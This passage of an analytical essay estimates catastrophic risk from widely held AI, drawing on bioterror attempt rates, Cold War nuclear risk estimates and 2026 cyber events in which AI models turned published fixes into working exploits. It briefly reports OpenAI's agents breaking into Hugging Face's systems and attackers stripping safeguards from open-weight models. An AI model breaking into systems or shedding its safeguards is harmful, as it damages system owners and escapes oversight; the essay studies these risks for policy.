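Much of the present safety comes from lack of skill, so low rates of trying are reassuring only while few people are able to cause mass harm. Righetti counts about 220 million people worldwide with enough money to engineer a virus, whatever their education. If all of them also had the skill, his baseline rates would produce two to three attempts a year. With his 20% chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, that would mean roughly one epidemic every two years. Nobody expects AI to give them all that skill soon, and getting close would take a long period of steadily improving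 assistance.

Expected deaths depend just as much on the size of the epidemic. Righetti's estimates of the average death toll are mostly between 1 million and 4.5 million, but between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million. Those unlikely epidemics therefore account for more than half of the expected deaths. Forecasters in the survey thought human-caused epidemics of that size were much less likely than the history of natural ones would suggest. Righetti estimates 14,000 expected deaths a year from AI coaching alone, and 50,000 if AI also helped attackers find new viruses.

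Both sides could accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because they would use different numbers. The hardest number to estimate is the rate at which holders would try to cause mass harm. A quarter of the forecasters in the second survey initially put the annual outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, and public data can't show who is right. Intelligence agencies may know more. Motives also become more and less common over time. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. Even an accurate past rate could therefore be wrong for a long future period.

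Skill is easier to measure than intent. The forecasters said in advance that their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% a year if a new trial found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half succeeded. A larger and longer repeat of the trial with current models would probably do more to settle the argument than another survey.

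## The Cold War nuclear standoff as a precedent

Forecasts of the risk from decades of widely held dangerous AI have no historical record to draw on, and the nuclear standoff is the nearest substitute. Rival states have faced each other with nuclear weapons continuously since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The danger is a state risk, meaning that it accumulates the longer the standoff lasts. Researchers have tried for decades to estimate the annual risk of nuclear war.

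### Estimates of the annual risk

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, borrowed a method from the nuclear power industry. Engineers can't count meltdowns that have never happened, so they break a meltdown into smaller failures, estimate the chance of each one, and multiply. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) describes how he applied this method to one route to war, a crisis over Cuba. On this route, a possible trigger occurs, it leads to a crisis, someone uses a nuclear weapon, and the fighting escalates to full-scale war. He counted three possible triggers in 50 years (6% a year), one of which led to a crisis, so he put the chance of a crisis at about 2% a year.

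No data exist for the last two steps. Full-scale war has a 0.02% chance per year if each of them has a 10% chance, and a 0.5% chance per year if each has a 50% chance. Hellman published this range in 2008 and called it a lower bound because it ignores every other route to war.

Hellman's later estimate of the risk of nuclear war is about 1% a year, meaning somewhere between 0.3% and 3%. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he considers 10% too high because the world has survived more than six decades of deterrence. He considers 0.1% too low because it would mean present policies could continue for about a thousand years before war became likely. At the past rate, that period would include about 15 crises as bad as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

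The second half of this argument depends on how dangerous such a crisis is, and those who managed the 1962 crisis disagreed about that. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. If one such crisis occurs every 66 years, Kennedy's lower figure gives a risk of 0.5% a year and Bundy's gives 0.015%. If Bundy was right, the world would have about an 86% chance of getting through 15 such crises without a nuclear war, and Hellman would have no good reason to rule out 0.1%.

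Later evidence makes Bundy's figure look too low. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain thought war might already have started and ordered his men to arm the torpedo, but another officer talked him out of it. This became public only forty years later. Hellman considers 25% a reasonable estimate of the chance that the captain would have used the torpedo, though the story depends heavily on one man's memory. Early in the crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers favoured invading Cuba. They didn't know that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons for repelling an invasion.

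Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* gives incomplete information, inappropriate acts by subordinates and missteps as reasons why that crisis could have escalated. In a near miss, something still prevented the disaster, so it matters how many safeguards were left. On the submarine there may have been only one. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that public lists of close calls are incomplete because governments keep some secret.

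*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models inadvertent war in much more detail. In such a war, the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The paper uses a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would cause this. For each combination, the model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that nobody corrects the mistake and the chance that a leader then launches, and it adds up the results.

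The rates of false alarms come mainly from American records for 1977 to 1983. In those years, operators met between 43 and 255 times a year to examine a possible sign of attack from one type of sensor. In each of those years, a second type of sensor seemed to confirm an attack either twice or not at all. No American alarm is known to have reached the next stage, in which the president decides whether to launch. A Russian alarm did in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a possible missile from an American submarine. The Russian leadership decided not to respond.

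Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. The median risk was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

The chance that a leader would launch has the weakest evidence behind it. For steps that have never failed, the model starts by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusts for the cases in which nothing went wrong. With only one such case, this gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader launches, which mostly reflects how few cases there are. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high and that the model leaves out many ways to fail. Their median is close to Hellman's 1%, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because his figure covers every route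 to war and theirs covers only mistakes by two countries.

Surveys of forecasters mostly give lower figures. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median specialist said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. In a 1997 survey, experts gave a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, and non-experts gave 30%. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but there was an 80% chance of that even if the estimate was right.

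Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gives a combined forecast of 0.35% for the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022. Rethink Priorities combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters, and estimated a 1.1% annual chance of any nuclear war and a 0.38% annual chance of one between the United States and Russia.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
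| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war by one route | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, later | Full-scale war by any route | about 1% (0.3–3%) |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war by mistake | median 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues, specialists | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.26%, spread over 20 years |
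| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.05%, spread over 20 years |

The central figures differ by a factor of about twenty, partly because they are for different events. Individual forecasters can disagree far more. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

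### What 77 quiet years can prove

The world went 77 years, from 1949 to 2026, without a nuclear war. If the risk was a steady 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long was 0.99<sup>77</sup>, or about 46%. The chance was 93% if the risk was 0.1% a year, about 10% if it was 3%, and only one in 3,300 if it was 10%. The absence of war therefore almost rules out a steady risk of 10% a year but is only weak evidence against 1%. Someone who initially thought 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally likely should now assign them probabilities of about 67%, 33% and 0.02%.

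Barrett and colleagues applied a similar test to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. At the 95% confidence level, those years rule out only an average risk above 8% a year. With 77 years, the limit falls to 3.8%.

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an event in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without one. For *n* = 77, that is 1/79, or about 1.3%. The 1.3% figure gives little independent support to Hellman's estimate because the figure comes largely from the rule's starting assumption that every annual risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Jeffreys' prior, another standard starting assumption, puts more weight on very low and very high risks and gives 0.6%.

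Survival may be weaker evidence than these calculations suggest, because nobody would be left to record a war that killed everyone. If 1,000 copies of the Earth had each faced a 3% annual risk of such a war from 1949, about 96 would have reached 2026. Historians in all 96 would necessarily find 77 years without one, just as historians in a much safer world would.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. John Leslie's counterexample is a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. The problem is also smaller for a war that leaves survivors to record it, and a nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left many. The same holds for an AI-enabled attack that kills ten million people, so years without one are evidence that the risk is low, though weak evidence. If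 the risk were 10% a year, there would still be a 59% chance of five years without an attack. Ruling out a 10% annual risk with 95% confidence takes 29 years without an attack, and ruling out 1% takes 299. In most of the takeoff cases considered earlier, the interval is shorter than 29 years.

### Whether the risk fell with time

All these calculations assume the same risk every year, which is certainly wrong. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than 10% of the total risk over 66 years, though it made up 0.13% of that time. Suppose the chance of war was one in three in 1962 and 0.1% in every other year. The chance of surviving all 77 years would be 62%, higher than with a steady 1% annual risk, yet the risk in an ordinary year would be a tenth as high. The record cannot show which of these two patterns is closer to the truth.

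Some of these dangers have probably shrunk. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a hotline so that their leaders could communicate directly in a crisis. The United States also began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that open only with a code from higher command. The Cuban crisis had shown why such control was needed. On the same day as the submarine incident, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and the main safeguard against a pilot firing one was his own discipline.

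Arms control helped reduce the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to an estimated 12,241, according to Global Challenges Foundation (2025). The number of warheads is a poor measure of the chance of war, though, because a false alarm is as convincing when the other side has 1,000 missiles as when it has 10,000. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, notes that analysts still warned of inadvertent war after both arsenals had shrunk. In the fault-tree model, giving leaders more time to decide by keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts would cut the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

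The risk can also rise again. The Metaculus forecasters thought the risk in 2022 was similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, the annual risk rises from 1.2% to 17%. He had considered 10% a year too high as a long-run average, so 17% makes sense only as a temporary peak. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to lapse in February 2026 unless the two countries extended it.

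In a 2009 statistical study of military disputes, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that new nuclear states tend to be more dangerous than experienced ones. The superpower record fits this, since the worst crises over Berlin and Cuba came within about thirteen years of the first Soviet test. But very few states have built a bomb, and many did so because they already had a dangerous rival. Some of the trouble in their early nuclear years may come from that rivalry rather than from inexperience.

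### Whether more nuclear states mean more danger

Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, two American political scientists, had the best-known argument about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is. Waltz thought a gradual spread could make the world safer, because leaders don't need to be especially wise to avoid a war that would destroy their own cities, and even a small arsenal is enough to deter an enemy. Sagan replied that the organisations handling the weapons have accidents, hide their mistakes and pursue their own interests. He added that new nuclear states might have weak civilian control of their militaries, or leave their weapons so exposed that a rival is tempted to strike first.

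The specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues held views closer to Sagan's. They spread the risk fairly evenly across five rivalries, although they considered Russia and NATO the most dangerous pair. The median specialist thought that if Iran acquired nuclear weapons, the risk of a catastrophe would rise by 50%. By that estimate, a tenth nuclear state would raise the risk by far more than one-ninth, presumably because it would make one particular conflict much more dangerous. These are opinions, but the Cuban near misses also fit Sagan's account well, since no leader chose to send a spy plane into Soviet airspace that day.

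The number of nuclear states grew much more slowly than Kennedy feared. In 1963 he said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 of them. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. The number of nuclear states rose from one in 1945 to nine in 2006, when North Korea first tested a weapon, so it doubled about every 19 years. If it had doubled every 17 months, as in several of the earlier examples, the same growth would have taken about four and a half years.

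Kennedy's forecast may have been reasonable, because governments acted on fears like his. They negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States protected allies that might otherwise have built their own bombs. But their task was easier because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Nuclear diplomacy was possible because few states held the weapons. Two leaders could share a hotline, and nine governments can in principle sign a treaty, but thousands of people with copies of an open-weight model can't do either. Faster growth in the number of holders also makes them less experienced on average. If the number doubles every 17 months, about 39% of holders at any time have had the capability for less than a year, against less than 4% if it doubles every 19 years. If Horowitz is right about inexperience, and if it affects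 individuals as it does states, many holders of dangerous AI would be in their riskiest early years for as long as the growth continued.

The nuclear estimates can't give the risk per AI holder. A risk of 1% a year shared among nine states is about 0.11% each. If 2,000 people with dangerous AI each posed that much risk, the chance of a catastrophe would be 89% a year. But the risk from states comes mostly from crises between them, while an individual has to want to kill on a large scale, a motive the nuclear record doesn't measure. Righetti's estimates of how many people try are thousands of times lower than 0.11% a year.

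Nuclear programmes are also much easier to detect. Enrichment plants are large, test explosions register on seismometers, and American spy planes photographed the missile sites in Cuba. But someone running a downloaded model on a rented server looks like any other customer. Inspections like those used in arms control might work for the largest training clusters, but they would do little about older models already in circulation, a problem Toner pointed out.

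The scarcity that limited the spread of nuclear weapons also doesn't apply to published AI models. Unlike a state that gives away plutonium, a developer that publishes a model still has it, and so does everyone who downloads it. For biology, the nearest equivalent to plutonium is probably the synthetic DNA that Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to screen.

It is usually clear who launched a ballistic missile, because satellites and radar can detect roughly where it came from. Tracing malware or a pathogen may take months and may never identify the attacker. This difficulty matters even when the attacker doesn't want a nuclear war. Under the American and Russian procedures that Barrett and colleagues describe, losing a warning sensor during a crisis could count as evidence of an attack. A hacker who disabled a radar at the wrong moment might therefore help start a nuclear war. Widespread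 hacking ability could raise the risk of nuclear war, an effect that no estimate of AI-enabled bioterrorism includes.

The threat of retaliation may still restrain states that hold dangerous AI, but it won't deter a lone attacker who expects to die, so Waltz's optimism doesn't apply to widely held AI. Sagan's concern still applies, because a company with careless security or a badly supervised laboratory can cause harm without its leaders intending it.

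The most useful lesson from the nuclear case is to study near misses. Years without a disaster reveal little about a small risk, but one detailed account of a near miss can change an estimate of that risk by a factor of ten or more. Accounts that a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis became public only about forty years later. Governments could avoid such delays with AI by requiring developers and DNA suppliers to report foiled attempts at misuse and serious safety failures promptly, at least in confidence. For pathogens, though, there may be few near misses to report.

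The nuclear case is less encouraging about how quickly people adopt protections. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. The median specialist in the 2024 survey thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 25%, but gave it only a 15% chance of being set up, or 25% with $500 million of funding. If nine governments that have lived with the danger for decades may not build such a network, it seems optimistic to expect thousands of hospitals and utilities to improve their defences against AI-enabled attacks every year unless something frightens them into it.

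## Whether cyber defence kept pace in 2026

Cybersecurity was the first real-world test of whether defences can improve as fast as dangerous AI spreads. During 2026, AI became much better at finding software flaws and building attacks on them. Anthropic kept its best hacking model from the public, but less than five months later anyone could download one that was nearly as good. In October, a series of critical flaws put a large share of the world's websites at risk.

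By a simple standard, defence keeps pace if people install the fix for a flaw before attackers have a working attack on it. This standard is strict, because a late fix does no harm if nobody attacks in the meantime. But researchers can check within weeks whether it is met, whereas catastrophes are far too rare to use as a measure.

### Why more investment can help attackers first

A *zero-day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's maker does not. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the number of zero-days when attackers and defenders both search harder. In their model a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds *D* at random and fixes those. The attacker can expect to be left with

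$$E[S] = \min(N,A)\times\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

Suppose there are ten flaws, and both sides search at random and find the same number. If each finds two, the attacker has on average 1.6 flaws that the defender missed. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More searching by both sides helps attackers at first, because two small random searches rarely find the same flaws, but it eventually helps defenders, because they find nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the defender eventually has enough troops to cover the whole front.

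The model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated. Automated tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, which the paper shows would favour the defender. According to the paper, defence wins decisively in the long run if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

The model also assumes that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, and this assumption mattered more in 2026. In practice, someone has to write and publish a fix, and then every user has to install it. Attackers can study the published fix, so for a user who never updates, each flaw that defenders find and publish is one more that attackers know about. The table extends the ten-flaw example to such a user, assuming that attackers can turn every published fix into an attack.

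| Flaws found by each side | Usable against someone who installs every fix at once | Usable against someone who never updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

When defenders search heavily for vulnerabilities, careful users eventually become safe, but everyone else ends up worse off. Most users fall somewhere in between, so their safety depends largely on how quickly they update and how quickly attackers can exploit a published fix.

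### Glasswing and the Firefox fixes

Early in the year, AI was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. InfoQ (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had tried hundreds of times to exploit dozens of flaws in the Firefox browser. It succeeded twice, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's protections. Anthropic said this gave defenders a temporary advantage.

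Defenders had lost their advantage by April. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, through which it released the model only to selected defenders. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to build complete attacks. Roughly 50 partners were using the model by late May.

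Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had the most visible success. Opus 4.6 had already helped it find 22 security flaws. On 21 April, Bobby Holley of Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that the new version of Firefox fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. Any one of them would have caused alarm in 2025. Mozilla said that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided that defenders can patch their software and get the patches to users quickly.

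The figure of 271 overstates the number of separate ways into a user's computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that an attacker would have to combine a number of these flaws with others to compromise the browser fully. Still, some were of a kind that older automated testing rarely finds, so Mozilla was probably making real progress in reducing Firefox's stock of flaws.

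Many other projects had a harder time. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said its AI had also found thousands of severe defects in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Few of those projects have a staff close to the size of Mozilla's. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* argues that fixing flaws was always going to be harder than finding them.

### How quickly a fix becomes an attack

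In June, Anthropic published the best measurement of the race between fixing software flaws and exploiting them. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave six models the published fixes for 18 Firefox flaws and tested whether each model could build a working attack on the unfixed version. They ran a similar test on 21 Windows flaws without giving the models the source code.

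| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox | Windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working attacks | 8 | 8 |
| Usual wait for the fix | Median of 19 days between publication and release | 7 days to reach 90% of managed devices; forced restart on day 11 |

The first Firefox attack took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The Windows attacks cost about $2,000 each. Firefox updates automatically, so it is close to the best case for defenders, yet its users typically waited 19 days for a fix that the model could sometimes turn into an attack on the first day.

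Waiting a few weeks to install a fix used to be fairly safe. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Organisations also used to postpone fixes for flaws that looked hard to exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14.

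The test makes attacking look easier than it is. The Firefox attacks targeted one browser component in isolation, and the Windows attacks would help only someone who already had limited access to the machine. An attacker also has to find victims, reach them and avoid detection. Few people could use Mythos Preview in June. Opus 4.8, the best of Anthropic's public models in the test, built two Firefox attacks with its safeguards off and none on Windows.

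Real attackers were already fast in some cases. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo after less than ten hours. These cases don't show that the attackers used AI, but a fix that takes weeks would probably arrive too late to stop attacks this fast.

Researchers who find a flaw have usually given the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before going public. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand argues that this no longer works, partly because others are now more likely to have found the same flaw. His point complicates Garfinkel and Dafoe's conclusion that defenders benefit when attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. That holds if the defender fixes a shared flaw immediately, but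 if the fix takes 90 days, an attacker with the same tools has up to 90 days to exploit it.

### Open weights and the weekly update

When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, hacking ability close to that of Mythos Preview became available beyond Anthropic's partners. In Epoch AI's tests, described in *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours. An attacker could have stolen files from the computer of a user who opened a malicious web page. Mozilla fixed the vulnerability on 27 October, after Epoch notified it.

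By then Mozilla had moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. The six releases came out over about 39 days, or one every six and a half days. That is a big improvement on 19 days but still several times too slow to beat an attack that takes a day or two. Mozilla would have to deliver fixes within hours or keep them out of public view until users have them. Epoch recommends shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

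The same model failed against Chrome even after Epoch had spent about $100,000. Chrome was therefore at least a hundred times more expensive to attack than another browser. A better model might still break it, but the result suggests that hardening a target can delay attackers considerably, even after everyone has the model.

### The October flaws

Five serious security problems became public between 16 and 23 October, and people in the industry began calling the month Black October. The security company Hacktron followed up on them in early November. Attackers were also exploiting an older flaw in one of the affected products, GitLab, which software teams use to store and build their code.

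| Software | Fix available | First known attack | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHP, a language that runs many websites | 21 October | 17 October | Widespread attempts; 24 firewalls taken over in one campaign |
| Brotli, a data-compression tool | 21 October | By 26 October | One documented attempt, which failed in all 50 laboratory replays; few details of successful attacks |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | 17 October | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners; nobody has published a count |
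| GitLab, new flaw | 21 October | None reported | None reported |
| GitLab, older flaw | 12 October | By 20 October | Attempts, including one on the Alpine Linux project |
| eMudhra, which vouches for websites' identities | 17 October (keys blocked) | None reported | No confirmed misuse |

Defenders clearly acted before attackers in one case, when Chrome blocked eMudhra's weak keys within two hours of the report. They were too late with PHP, where Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack four days before the flaws became public. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the details so early. A fix for Plex had been available for more than two months, but many owners had not installed it.

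PHP is the most informative case because defenders had the better AI. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that two groups discovered the flaws. The AI company Calif used OpenAI's leading models, as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, and Google's Wiz used its own. People had suspected such an attack was possible since 2004, but nobody could make it work. (Two groups finding it in the same season after more than twenty years is some evidence for correlated discovery.)

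Details then leaked before a fix existed, and on the same day OpenAI announced it had found critical flaws in PHP. Around 70% of websites reportedly run PHP, and volunteers were doing much of the work on the fix. The official release did not cover older versions. Cloudflare's chief executive said attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions. AI-assisted defence succeeded in finding the flaws, but the organisation that had to respond wasn't ready.

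Installing the fix then went fairly well by ordinary standards. Wiz found that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in the first week. At that rate, fewer than 4% would have remained vulnerable after three weeks, but the decline probably slowed because attentive owners update first. Nearly half of the organisations originally affected still had at least one vulnerable machine after a week.

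Many owners didn't know they were running PHP. The confirmed attacks were on firewalls, whose control panels use it internally. A week after the fix came out, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might be affected. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and 144 as fixed, and was still investigating 354.

Even skilled server owners made mistakes. Alpine Linux, whose members build an operating system, tried to patch its GitLab server but installed version 19.3.4 instead of 19.3.5, which had the fix. It upgraded again after the attack, but the hole stayed open because its setup lacked a component that GitLab repairs only in its official packages. Alpine found no sign that the attacker had got in but couldn't rule it out, so it rebuilt the server and reset every password.

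### How much harm followed

The confirmed damage was small given the millions of attempts. The largest documented campaign took over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. In its own data, Wiz saw no complete successful attack through the PHP flaws. These counts are minimums, because some victims won't have noticed an attack yet and others will have not reported it.

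One reason is that the PHP attack needs careful adjustment for each target. Hacktron found that the leading closed models could adapt it to a new target within hours, while the open models it tested could not do so at all. The gap between closed and open models therefore probably protected people in October, though Hacktron expects it to narrow. The company that discovered the firewall campaign found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack.

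None of this came close to causing mass casualties or a collapse of infrastructure, even though by the strict standard defence often failed to keep pace in October. Attackers were slow to use what was available to them, or were mostly after money, as the miners on Plex servers suggest. This is reassuring about ordinary criminals, but it provides little evidence about a state or terrorist group that wanted to shut down a power grid, because none is known to have tried.

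### Who gets the best tools

In early November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. It went first to a limited number of customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals. The Vanguard USA (2026), summarising other outlets' reports, writes that the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. For Linux, the operating system on most servers, one outlet reported that the model developed attacks for 948 flaws, and another that it prepared patches for 948 "potential issues" at a cost of $1.2 million. If that cost is right, each issue cost about $1,270, which is cheap enough to search much of the world's important software.

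OpenAI says the owners have patched all the flaws it reported, but the patches still have to reach the machines that run the code. OpenAI has also announced a $1 billion initiative to support people who protect systems such as electrical grids and water supplies. Because those systems are hard to patch, money for staff may help them more than another model would.

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage. An attacker can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and ask it anything, while the closed model may refuse a legitimate tester's requests. The complaint applies most to small firms and independent researchers, who are less likely than a company like Mozilla to get into a vetted programme.

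Open models do help some of these people. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, though a critic in the same article calls that overstated. Delangue is right that a good defence can be copied easily. But Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending everything, and there were several examples in October. The PHP fix depended on volunteers, hundreds of manufacturers and thousands of administrators, and a single attacker could exploit any machine they missed.

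Faster vetting seems a better answer to the complaint than looser rules for everyone. Wider supervised access would speed up defence without adding many holders of dangerous capability.

### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

When Anthropic announced Glasswing in April, it wrote that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. Three days later, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

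A few weeks before October's disclosures, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that these warnings had been wrong, calling them a falsifiable prediction that was set to fail. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He thought that if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April, there would have been more cyber incidents but the world would have been "more or less fine".

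In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) partly reconsiders his argument. He largely stands by it, but nervously, and stresses that he is not a security expert. He expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for it. He also gives more credit to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had predicted "chaos". Lambert says the chaos has so far mostly affected people who run large digital products.

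Lambert is right that the worst predictions haven't come true. The Firefox attack also supports his point that a flaw is only one step, since the attacker still has to get people to visit a particular website. Some of the alarming news has other explanations. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, paused withdrawals in late October because of a suspected theft of billions, but as Lambert notes, that industry has long been losing money to hackers.

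One weakness in his comparison is that defenders had a head start. GLM-5.3 became available in late August, more than four and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that time Mozilla fixed 271 flaws and began updating Firefox weekly, and about 50 organisations searched their own software for flaws. September may have been quiet because of that work, so it doesn't show that an open release in April would have been equally quiet. Two months is also a short time for attackers to learn a new tool. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, guessed on 22 October that things would get much worse before they got better and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months.

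The two sides also disagree less than their wording suggests. "Severe", "disaster" and "fine" have no agreed measure, and nobody stated in April how many hospitals or power companies would have to fail for the warning to count as correct. If Anthropic or its critics want to be able to settle the next such dispute, they should write down numbers beforehand.

### A backlog or a lasting loss of ground

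The number of newly disclosed flaws is rising very fast. Lambert expects it to level off once people have worked through the old flaws. But new flaws could instead keep arriving as fast as AI finds old ones, and the number of disclosures won't show which is happening for some time.

Suppose a body of software has 1,000 flaws, defenders find and fix half of the remaining stock per year, and programmers add *a* new ones per year. The stock then changes at the rate

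$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a - 0.5N$$

The stock falls towards 200 if *a* is 100 and rises towards 1,200 if *a* is 600. In the first year, defenders would find about 415 flaws with the lower value and 521 with the higher one, a difference that random variation could easily hide. After five years, they would be finding about 133 a year with the lower value and 592 with the higher one.

A better early sign would come from running the same model on the same program every few months, with the same budget. If it finds fewer flaws each time, the stock of undiscovered flaws is shrinking. The 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox don't show whether this is happening, because a newer model can find flaws that older ones would always have missed. The flaws' age also helps show whether they come from a backlog or from new code. The PHP flaws had gone unconfirmed for two decades, which is consistent with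 a backlog. If most flaws found in 2028 were in code written in 2027, programmers, or the AI systems writing code for them, would be refilling the stock.

Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the supply of flaws directly, by rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common kinds of error. Anthropic has also used formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that a program meets its requirements, to check more than 100 open-source libraries. Sundararajan cautions that such a proof is only as good as the requirements people wrote down. Either method would lower *a*, and neither depends on installing a patch before attackers exploit a flaw.

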